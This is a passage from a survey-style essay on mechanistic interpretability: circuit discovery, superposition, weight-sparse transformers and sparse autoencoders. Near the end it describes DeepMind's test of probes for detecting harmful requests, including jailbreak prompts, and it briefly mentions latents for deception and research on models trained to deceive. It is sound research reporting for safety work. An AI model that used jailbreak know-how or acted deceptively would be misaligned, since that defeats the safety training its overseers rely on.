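The derivative measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in the signal. Two forward runs and one backward run give the values for every connection. On average across the test tasks, this shortcut recovered known circuits better than ACDC did. Arthur Conmy co-authored this paper as well as the IOI paper, which traced a circuit by hand, and the ACDC paper, which automated the tracing. All three appeared in less than a year.

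The shortcut assumes that effects grow in a straight line, which isn't always true of a neural network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a later fix that uses integrated gradients, which combine the derivatives at several points between the two runs. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, instead treats the choice of connections as an optimization problem. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers another correction to the approximation.

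New search methods are still appearing. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to prune connections so that it can find circuits for unseen behaviors without starting from scratch each time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) came out the same month. *S^3martCirc* (September 2026) compares its method with six others and still uses GPT-2 and IOI.

With so many methods, researchers needed a common test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with four tasks, four main models and a public leaderboard. It scores a circuit *C* by its faithfulness,

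*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *N* is the full model, ∅ is the model with every part patched, and *m* is the gap between the logits for the right answer and for the answer to the altered prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Because larger circuits usually score better, the benchmark compares methods across many circuit sizes.

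That November, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported on an open competition using MIB. Only three teams entered the circuit track, with eight methods between them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best entries reduced the average distance from perfect faithfulness from 0.03 to 0.02. Gains on a second measure, which rewards circuits that improve performance, were larger. Several of the winning methods combined existing ones. New search methods therefore have little left to gain on the first measure for well-studied tasks, and this part of the research direction looks crowded even though few teams entered.

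### Results that depend on the prompts

Some critics doubt that a circuit is a property of the model rather than of the prompts and interventions researchers chose. Results from Conmy and colleagues support this doubt, because ACDC did poorly on two tiny transformers with known algorithms when it patched in signals from other prompts, but recovered their circuits perfectly when it replaced the signals with zeros. Mueller and colleagues point out that the altered prompt partly defines the task. If the altered IOI sentence contains a random new name, the experiment shows how the model prefers Mary to that name, which may not be how it prefers Mary to John.

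Even the model's basic score on IOI varies between papers, each of which used its own prompts and scoring rules. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3 percent, Mueller and colleagues reported 92 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported 79.7 percent.

MIB uses a fixed altered prompt for each example. This makes methods comparable, but it can't show that a circuit would be the same with a different altered prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead extracts a separate circuit for each prompt and keeps the parts that recur across many of them.

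### Missing parts and causal scrubbing

The IOI circuit is also incomplete. GPT-2 small keeps 87 percent of its usual logit gap when every head outside the circuit is knocked out. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5 percent, because eight "backup" heads compensated. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, had produced the backups. According to comments on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-Neo seems to have backup heads too, though it was trained without dropout.

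The researchers therefore ran a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, this should do similar damage to both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads where the two results differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original gap of 3.56. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no clear interpretation, and the researchers left them for future work. An incomplete circuit can still be useful, since this one suggested the confusing "Mary" sentences. The problem remains open, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search that accounts for interactions between components.

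In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Researchers write down what information they think each part of a circuit passes on, then replace that part's activations with activations from another input that matches the original only on that information. For example, if the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, activations from any sentence with a repeated name in the same position should work equally well. If performance drops, the hypothesis is incomplete. In this example it would drop a little, because Wang and colleagues found that these heads also carry a weaker signal about which name is repeated.

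Researchers adopted one part of causal scrubbing, patching with activations from real inputs. Conmy and colleagues did this, citing the argument by Chan's group that zeros and averages put a model in states it never reaches by itself. The full procedure appears less often in later work. Neither MIB nor the 2025 competition scores circuits with it, and *S^3martCirc* reports only circuit size, accuracy and logit gap. This is probably because causal scrubbing needs a written interpretation of every part, while automated search produces a list of connections. Its absence from these later tests suggests that researchers have quietly abandoned the full procedure, but nobody seems to have counted its users.

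### Larger models and harder tasks

The most common doubt is whether results from GPT-2 small apply to models people use. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that drive its answer don't attend to either name. Researchers at DeepMind tried the approach on a far larger model, Chinchilla, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions (listed on LessWrong's *Transformer Circuits* page).

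The competition results help separate model size from task difficulty. The table gives the average distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best, for a random circuit and for attribution patching with integrated gradients.

| Task | Model | Random circuit | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 0.74 | 0.01 |
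| Multiple-choice questions about colors | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Harder school science questions | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

On IOI, the method does at least as well on a model nearly 70 times larger. It does worse on less familiar tasks, so up to this size the choice of task seems to matter more than the number of parameters. But these scores don't guarantee that the method found the right connections. Arad and colleagues also report that, on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the standard attribution methods scored between 0.71 and 0.81 at picking out the true connections, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

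Researchers have been slow to leave the familiar tasks, partly because attribution methods need pairs of matching prompts, which are hard to build. *CircuitKIT* (2026) says this difficulty has kept circuit discovery "largely confined to the canonical task set", and offers templates that turn ordinary datasets into suitable pairs. IOI is also so well known that it is a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's main groups of heads when simply asked about them, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

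A short list of connections also doesn't explain what each head does. Wang and colleagues worked that out by studying the heads in their circuit individually. A head in a larger model may do several jobs at once, which is one reason later researchers began building circuits from learned features instead of whole heads.

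## Superposition: from research question to background assumption

Circuits researchers had put off the problem of polysemantic neurons by studying models without MLP layers, and they had little evidence for superposition, the leading explanation. In June 2022 the Anthropic team admitted in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) that people often treated superposition as the default explanation simply because it seemed more intuitively compelling than the alternatives. Three months later, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that superposition does occur, at least in very small artificial networks. Much of the field then assumed that superposition occurred and worked on how to deal with it.

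### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows in advance which features a real network contains, so it's hard to prove that it has more of them than neurons. Elhage and colleagues got around this by inventing the features. Each input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

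*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, and *b* is a learned constant for each feature. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize Σ *I*(*i*) · (*x*(*i*) − *x*′(*i*))², where *I*(*i*) is the importance of feature *i*.

Column *i* of *W* is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. The entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the overlaps between these directions, which determine how much of one feature leaks into the reconstruction of another. This leakage is called interference. Features stored in perpendicular directions don't interfere, but *m* dimensions have room for only *m* such directions, so a network that stores more than *m* features must have some interference.

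The researchers trained such a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The overlap with each of the two farther directions is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Suppose only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Ignoring *b*, the five outputs before ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the two large negative errors and leaves the two small positive ones. A slightly negative *b* can shrink the remaining errors, but it also reduces the correct output. The trained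 networks had slightly longer directions to make up for this.

To show how much depends on ReLU, the table gives the total squared error when one feature is 1 and the rest are zero, averaged over the five features. The calculation treats all features as equally important and sets *b* to zero.

| Arrangement | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, three dropped | 0.60 | 0.60 |
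| Four features in opposite pairs, one dropped | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Five features in a pentagon | 1.50 | 0.19 |

Without ReLU, storing extra features hurts performance. This agrees with an older mathematical result that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU, the order reverses, and storing extra features helps. The pentagon does only slightly better than the opposite pairs here, but a negative *b* increases the difference.

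These figures assume that only one feature is active at a time. If the first and third features are both fully active, the pentagon's outputs are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0 and 0, so the strongest output is for the second feature, which is absent. If all five are fully active, their directions cancel out and *h* is zero. But features are rarely active together when they are sparse. In one of the paper's pentagon experiments, each feature was active 5 percent of the time, so two or more were active together on only about 2 percent of inputs. If each were active half the time, this would happen on 81 percent of inputs, and the pentagon would store the features very badly.

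### Sudden changes, and how far they generalize

Elhage and colleagues studied how a network moves from one arrangement to another by reducing the problem to two features and one dimension. The network can keep either feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions. The loss for each option changes gradually with the features' sparsity and relative importance, but the best option changes abruptly where two loss curves cross. The researchers called this a phase change. They found it encouraging because, if superposition has a sharp boundary, it should disappear completely under some conditions, and it might be possible to train useful networks under those conditions.

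Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the work before publication, and the paper includes their comments. Some of their results qualified the paper's findings. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without *b*, and found that one of the transitions was smooth. He also found another arrangement in which both features point the same way, so the network confuses them.

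Features in larger toy networks formed surprisingly regular shapes. When the researchers stored 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, each feature took up a fixed fraction of a dimension that depended on its shape, such as 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/4 for a tetrahedron. The researchers suspected that this regularity was partly a quirk of the setup. They also showed that a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. A network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features, although the obvious method uses two neurons per feature.

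There was much less evidence about real networks. The researchers' best argument was that their toy networks, like real ones, contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Their theory also predicts more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, which detect more specific things. The researchers thought superposition would probably occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometry would be the same.

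### SoLU and the attempt to train superposition away

Elhage and colleagues wanted to list all of a network's features, because such a list might let someone establish that none of the features takes part in, say, a circuit for deception. They kept the two options from 2020, training networks without superposition or unfolding the features afterwards. They also suggested combining the two by training a network with less superposition so that its features are easier to recover.

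Anthropic had already tried to reduce superposition during training. The method in *Softmax Linear Units*, known as SoLU, replaces the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting much larger shares. SoLU multiplies each number by its share, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, but one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature spread over many more neurons nearly vanishes.

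The SoLU activation function made neurons easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, restored the performance. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent.

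LayerNorm also enlarges the activations that SoLU has just shrunk. The researchers suspected that features spread over many neurons therefore survived as weak activations, which the evaluators missed because they looked only at strong ones. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand pieces of text for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. SoLU could give people a false sense that they had found all the features. The team later added a note that the paper's measure of interpretability was probably a poor guide for designing architectures.

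Bricken, Templeton and colleagues gave up on the approach fifteen months after the SoLU paper. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), they explained that they had even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, only one is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues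 concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a language model whose neurons each have a single meaning.

This argument also weakens the earlier paper, because the best evidence for superposition in real networks had been their polysemantic neurons, and the same team had now shown that such neurons can arise without superposition. The team still thought superposition was likely in ordinary models.

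### Recovering the features afterwards

In its *Circuits Updates* for May 2023, Anthropic's team was already discussing dictionary learning, a family of methods for recovering features from a trained network. Bricken and colleagues settled on one version, sparse autoencoders, and most of the field followed. Recovering features after training is attractive because it doesn't change the model, so researchers can study models that people already use without having to persuade a company to train a less capable one.

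Elhage and colleagues had foreseen some of the difficulties. Researchers don't know how many features to look for, and in a large model they might have to find a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. Training also makes their work harder, because the model has already learned whatever superposition improves its performance.

Bricken's team explored the combined approach too, but the method in their paper is applied to an ordinary model.

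### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers kept trying to build interpretable networks after Anthropic's decision. Sharkey and colleagues described interpretability by design as an active area in January 2025, though much of it had little to do with superposition. That November, OpenAI returned to the idea with language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. One of the researchers, Dan Mossing, had helped reproduce the toy-model results in 2022.

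SoLU limited how many neurons were strongly active, while this method limits how many connections each neuron has. To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks.

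Making a model's weights sparser without changing its size makes it easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards. They also trained some sparse models together with "bridges", maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. Researchers might be able to use the sparse model to explain the dense one, but the results are preliminary. In its announcement, OpenAI called the whole project a "very ambitious bet".

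Other researchers took up weight-sparse transformers within a year. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which isn't true of the ordinary model used for comparison. Its claim about a "large fraction" of all weights is less impressive, since it counts every zero as explained.

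*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used sparse models mainly as a tool. The researchers trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. They used five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90 percent zeros, to see whether conclusions about circuits depend on the level. The sparsest models have roughly 42 million nonzero weights, about the size at which OpenAI's team ran into difficulty. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) followed in August, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026), with a subtitle describing such models as "a Controlled Testbed for Mechanistic Interpretability", followed in October.

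It's too early to call this direction crowded. The work also doesn't disprove the 2023 argument that no architecture makes every neuron monosemantic, because a model can have circuits that people can follow even when many of its neurons aren't monosemantic.

### Citing superposition and studying it

A paper that cites *Toy Models of Superposition* may be testing the theory or just relying on it. Bricken and colleagues cite *Toy Models* early on to explain why neurons are the wrong units to study, then spend most of their paper on sparse autoencoders. Later papers that improve the autoencoder can cite it for the same reason, so its citation count can keep rising even if hardly anyone works on the original question. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had included superposition in their survey's chapter on the field's core hypotheses.

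Some researchers did continue the work:

- *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used toy networks with 1,000 features and found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, is a good way to control the amount of superposition. The original paper had listed such control as perhaps its most important open question in practice.
- Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied connections affected by interference between features. They regard these as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behavior in general rather than on one example.
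- *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposed a way to measure superposition using sparse autoencoders. This goes some way towards a test for it in real networks, but autoencoders already assume that activations are sums of sparse features.
- *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gave all features equal importance and studied when a network stores only some of them and when it stores them all.

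These four papers are too few to estimate the share of each kind of citation. Three rely heavily on toy networks, and the fourth uses them to check its measure. All four refine the theory of superposition without settling how well it describes a large language model.

Most evidence on that question has come from people studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. If neurons mixed many features together, one would expect the autoencoder features to give a sparser description. Still, a circuit can consist of a few neurons that each serve several functions, so the result doesn't rule out superposition.

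Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because they can have more neurons without much more computation when each input uses only some of them. Cammarata reported in 2026 that neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models seem about equally clean. This is some evidence against the prediction, though his audits counted the jobs each neuron does and didn't measure superposition directly.

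Leaving the superposition premise untested is risky because work built on it may not reveal that it is wrong. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features whether or not the network stores them in superposition. Researchers can spend years making the list longer or the reconstruction more accurate without learning whether the neurons needed to be decomposed at all. Cammarata's challenge to the original car circuit, six years after its publication, therefore mattered to people who had never worked on image models. If he is right, autoencoders could still be useful, but the main reason for preferring them to neurons would be weaker.

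"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) suggested a better test. Researchers would know the features of a model without superposition, even one too weak for practical use, and could look for them in an ordinary model. OpenAI's sparse models are not completely free of superposition, but with bridges to dense models they are a plausible place to start.

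## Sparse autoencoders: rapid crowding and DeepMind's withdrawal

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on a language model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If the superposition hypothesis is right, those directions might be the features the model has packed into a smaller number of neurons. Two groups applied the method to small language models in autumn 2023, and within a year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were training SAEs on much larger ones. In March 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority, partly because a much simpler method detected harmful requests better than SAEs did.

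### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of numbers *f*, most of which should be zero. The decoder uses the list to rebuild the vector:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x*′ = *Df* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching number in *f* measures how strongly that direction is present in *x*. Many papers call these directions features, but DeepMind's team calls them latents because a direction may not match any feature the model uses.

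Training minimizes the loss

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *f*(*i*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes the numbers in *f* towards zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. The directions in *D* all have length 1. Otherwise, halving every number in *f* and doubling the length of every direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

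A small example uses the vector (3, 4) and a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The table compares three ways to rebuild the vector, with λ = 1 and *c* = 0.

| Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The reconstructions in the first two rows are both exact, but the penalty is lower for the one with a single active latent. The third row has an even lower loss despite a worse reconstruction, because understating the latent reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. This side effect is called shrinkage, and several later variants tried to remove it.

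Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. After training, they collect the texts that activate a latent and describe what those texts have in common, or have a language model do so.

### Two papers in autumn 2023

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models from the Pythia family (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). The researchers came from the open research group EleutherAI, the MATS mentorship programme and two small safety organizations. To compare SAE latents with other ways of splitting up activations, they reused the test from OpenAI's GPT-2 project, which scores a written description by the correlation between the activations predicted from it and the real ones.

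SAE latents scored well above single neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in deeper layers and had almost vanished by the last one. Scores also varied a lot between latents. The first five in one layer ranged from −0.11, for a latent described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57. Other latents were easier to check by hand. Removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

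Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. One of the 512 MLP neurons in their one-layer model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096. The two groups had worked independently, both in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*.

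In most of machine learning, researchers can tell whether a method works from an easily measured number, such as the error on new data. Bricken and colleagues reported that they spent a long time looking for an equivalent for SAEs and found nothing satisfactory. Later SAE research had the same problem.

### Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

SAEs had worked on a one-layer model, but it wasn't clear that they would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

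One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, deception and power-seeking. The team warned readers not to read too much into these latents, since a latent that represents lying does not show that the model lies.

About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dictionary was also incomplete, with latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all when asked.

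In June 2024, OpenAI followed with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), which described an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Changes to the training method cut the share of dead latents to 7 percent. To measure how much the SAE missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while it predicted text. The SAE scored 98.2 percent on the usual scale, where 0 percent means setting the activations to zero and 100 percent means leaving them unchanged. But GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its computing power. The 98.2 percent looks good because setting a layer's activations to zero does so much damage that even a flawed reconstruction scores high.

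Outsiders couldn't inspect Claude or GPT-4, so they were limited in how far they could build on these results. DeepMind addressed this with *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a free suite of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. The main release had more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the two smaller models, with over 30 million latents in total. Training them took more than 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

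### Why so many groups could join

A student with a laptop could now type a sentence into a web page and see which latents became active. Someone with a little more computing power could download a dictionary and look for latents related to a subject such as grammatical tense or medical bias. Many of the application papers in a later survey of the field used dictionaries that someone else had trained.

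Training a new SAE also took little compute if it covered only one layer of a small model. In one 2026 study, training each SAE took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, using a free software library. A researcher could change the activation function or the penalty, train the new version overnight and compare it with the old one.

Researchers could easily compare variants because they had a standard score. They plotted reconstruction accuracy against the average number of active latents, and counted a variant as better if it was more accurate at the same number. Almost any sensible change could improve the curve slightly, which was enough for a paper.

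The people who used this score knew it was flawed. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own latent, which would earn a perfect score with one active latent at a time but explain nothing. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Still, the curve was the only measure everyone could compute, and new papers kept reporting it. By March 2025 there were enough SAE papers for Shu and colleagues to write a survey of them.

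### What the variants fixed

DeepMind's gated SAE was an early attempt to remove shrinkage. An ordinary encoder calculates both whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and the penalty distorts the strength. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues calculated the two separately and applied the penalty only to the first. This removed the shrinkage, and the gated SAE needed half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction.

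They then checked whether the better score made the latents easier to understand. Twelve raters judged whether each of 342 latents was interpretable, mostly without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. On a scale of 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes", gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The large gain on the standard score therefore came with at most a small gain in interpretability, which the score was supposed to represent.

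OpenAI's TopK method drops the penalty. It measures how well each latent matches the activation vector, keeps the *k* best matches and sets the rest to zero. In the example above, the three directions match (3, 4) with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only the third and rebuilds the vector exactly. But every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the text is. BatchTopK instead sets the total for a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

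JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, learns a threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so a threshold of 4.5 would also keep only the 5. These variants overlapped in both design and results, which is a sign of a crowded direction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that their gated encoder could be rewritten as a JumpReLU encoder, and in OpenAI's tests TopK and gated SAEs did about equally well on the standard score.

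These changes did not target a separate problem called absorption. Suppose one latent responds to words that start with S and another responds to the word "snake". On "snake", the SAE can use one fewer active latent if the "snake" latent also encodes the first letter. Anyone using the first latent to find words that start with S would then miss "snake" and have no warning that the list was incomplete.

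Matryoshka SAEs, published in 2025, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activations on its own. The small dictionaries have room only for general latents, so these have to activate even on inputs that specialized latents also cover. DeepMind's team thought this made substantial progress on absorption and cited it as the kind of SAE research it still wanted to see. A later test with known features showed that Matryoshka SAEs didn't solve the more basic problem of recovering a model's features.

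### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

By early 2025, DeepMind's researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs and still couldn't tell how good they were. In a post on the Alignment Forum that March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, they should already make some practical task easier. As the task, they chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised by jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

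DeepMind's researchers expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental correlations in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer opportunities to do so. If one of those latents represented harmful intent, the probe should work just as well on a new kind of jailbreak.

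The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to, say, repeat it in capitals or suggest synonyms. All the activations came from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

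- The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data.
- Probes using a single latent did much worse and couldn't even fit the training examples.
- Probes using about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to have the advantage.
- A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations.

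The last result helps explain the others, because a probe on the reconstruction can use everything the SAE kept. Its lower score suggests that the SAE lost some of the information about harmful intent. The Gemma Scope SAEs were also trained on little chat data. When the team trained them further on real chats, the gap to the linear probe shrank by only about half.

SAEs were useful in one respect. The researchers looked at the latents their probes relied on and noticed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before running the main tests. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the same false clues. The team thought it would probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

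Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to change course. They also pointed to negative results from other groups, to flaws in SAEs such as absorption, and to how rarely anyone had found a practical task where SAEs beat a simple alternative. Some of the team's other failed attempts never became papers. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field was probably "over-invested" in them. They planned to keep SAEs as a tool but work on other things, including models deliberately trained to deceive.

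### Similar results from other groups

Several groups had been running similar comparisons at the same time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets. According to Smith's team, SAE probes rarely outperformed ordinary ones, and did so only when many training labels were wrong or, possibly, when there was little training data. They worked best on simple concepts that happened to match a single latent.

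An Anthropic team did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. The team trained its classifier on each latent's highest value across the text, which helped much more on its task than on DeepMind's. Results like this can depend on which methods SAEs are compared with. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the advantage of SAE probes that combined information from a whole text shrank when Kantamneni's team gave ordinary probes a way to do the same.

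Researchers also use SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations. To make a model speak French, for example, they can increase the latents associated with French. The negative results that influenced DeepMind included those from AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

Steering a model with SAE latents can score much lower than steering its activations directly. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests steering towards a chosen language and scores whether the answers are both in that language and relevant. The simplest method subtracts the model's average activations on other text from its average on text in the target language, then adds the difference during generation. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this scored 84.5 when applied directly to the activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. The two versions used different layers,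 20 and 25, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Even so, the result gives little reason to train an SAE just to make a model answer in a particular language.

### Known features and random baselines

All these tests are limited because nobody knows the true features of a language model. If an SAE has no latent for harmful intent, the SAE may have missed the feature, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by inventing the features, as *Toy Models of Superposition* had done.

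They picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. This gave the SAEs an advantage, because nobody knows either number for a real model.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAEs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Yet the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent. All four found the most common features but missed nearly all the rare ones. This is worrying for safety work, where the concepts that matter may be rare.

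The TopK result may also be too optimistic for real models. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK closely matched 3 of 3,200. But TopK seems to depend heavily on the choice of *k*. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4 percent at *k* = 20 to 23.4 percent at *k* = 50.

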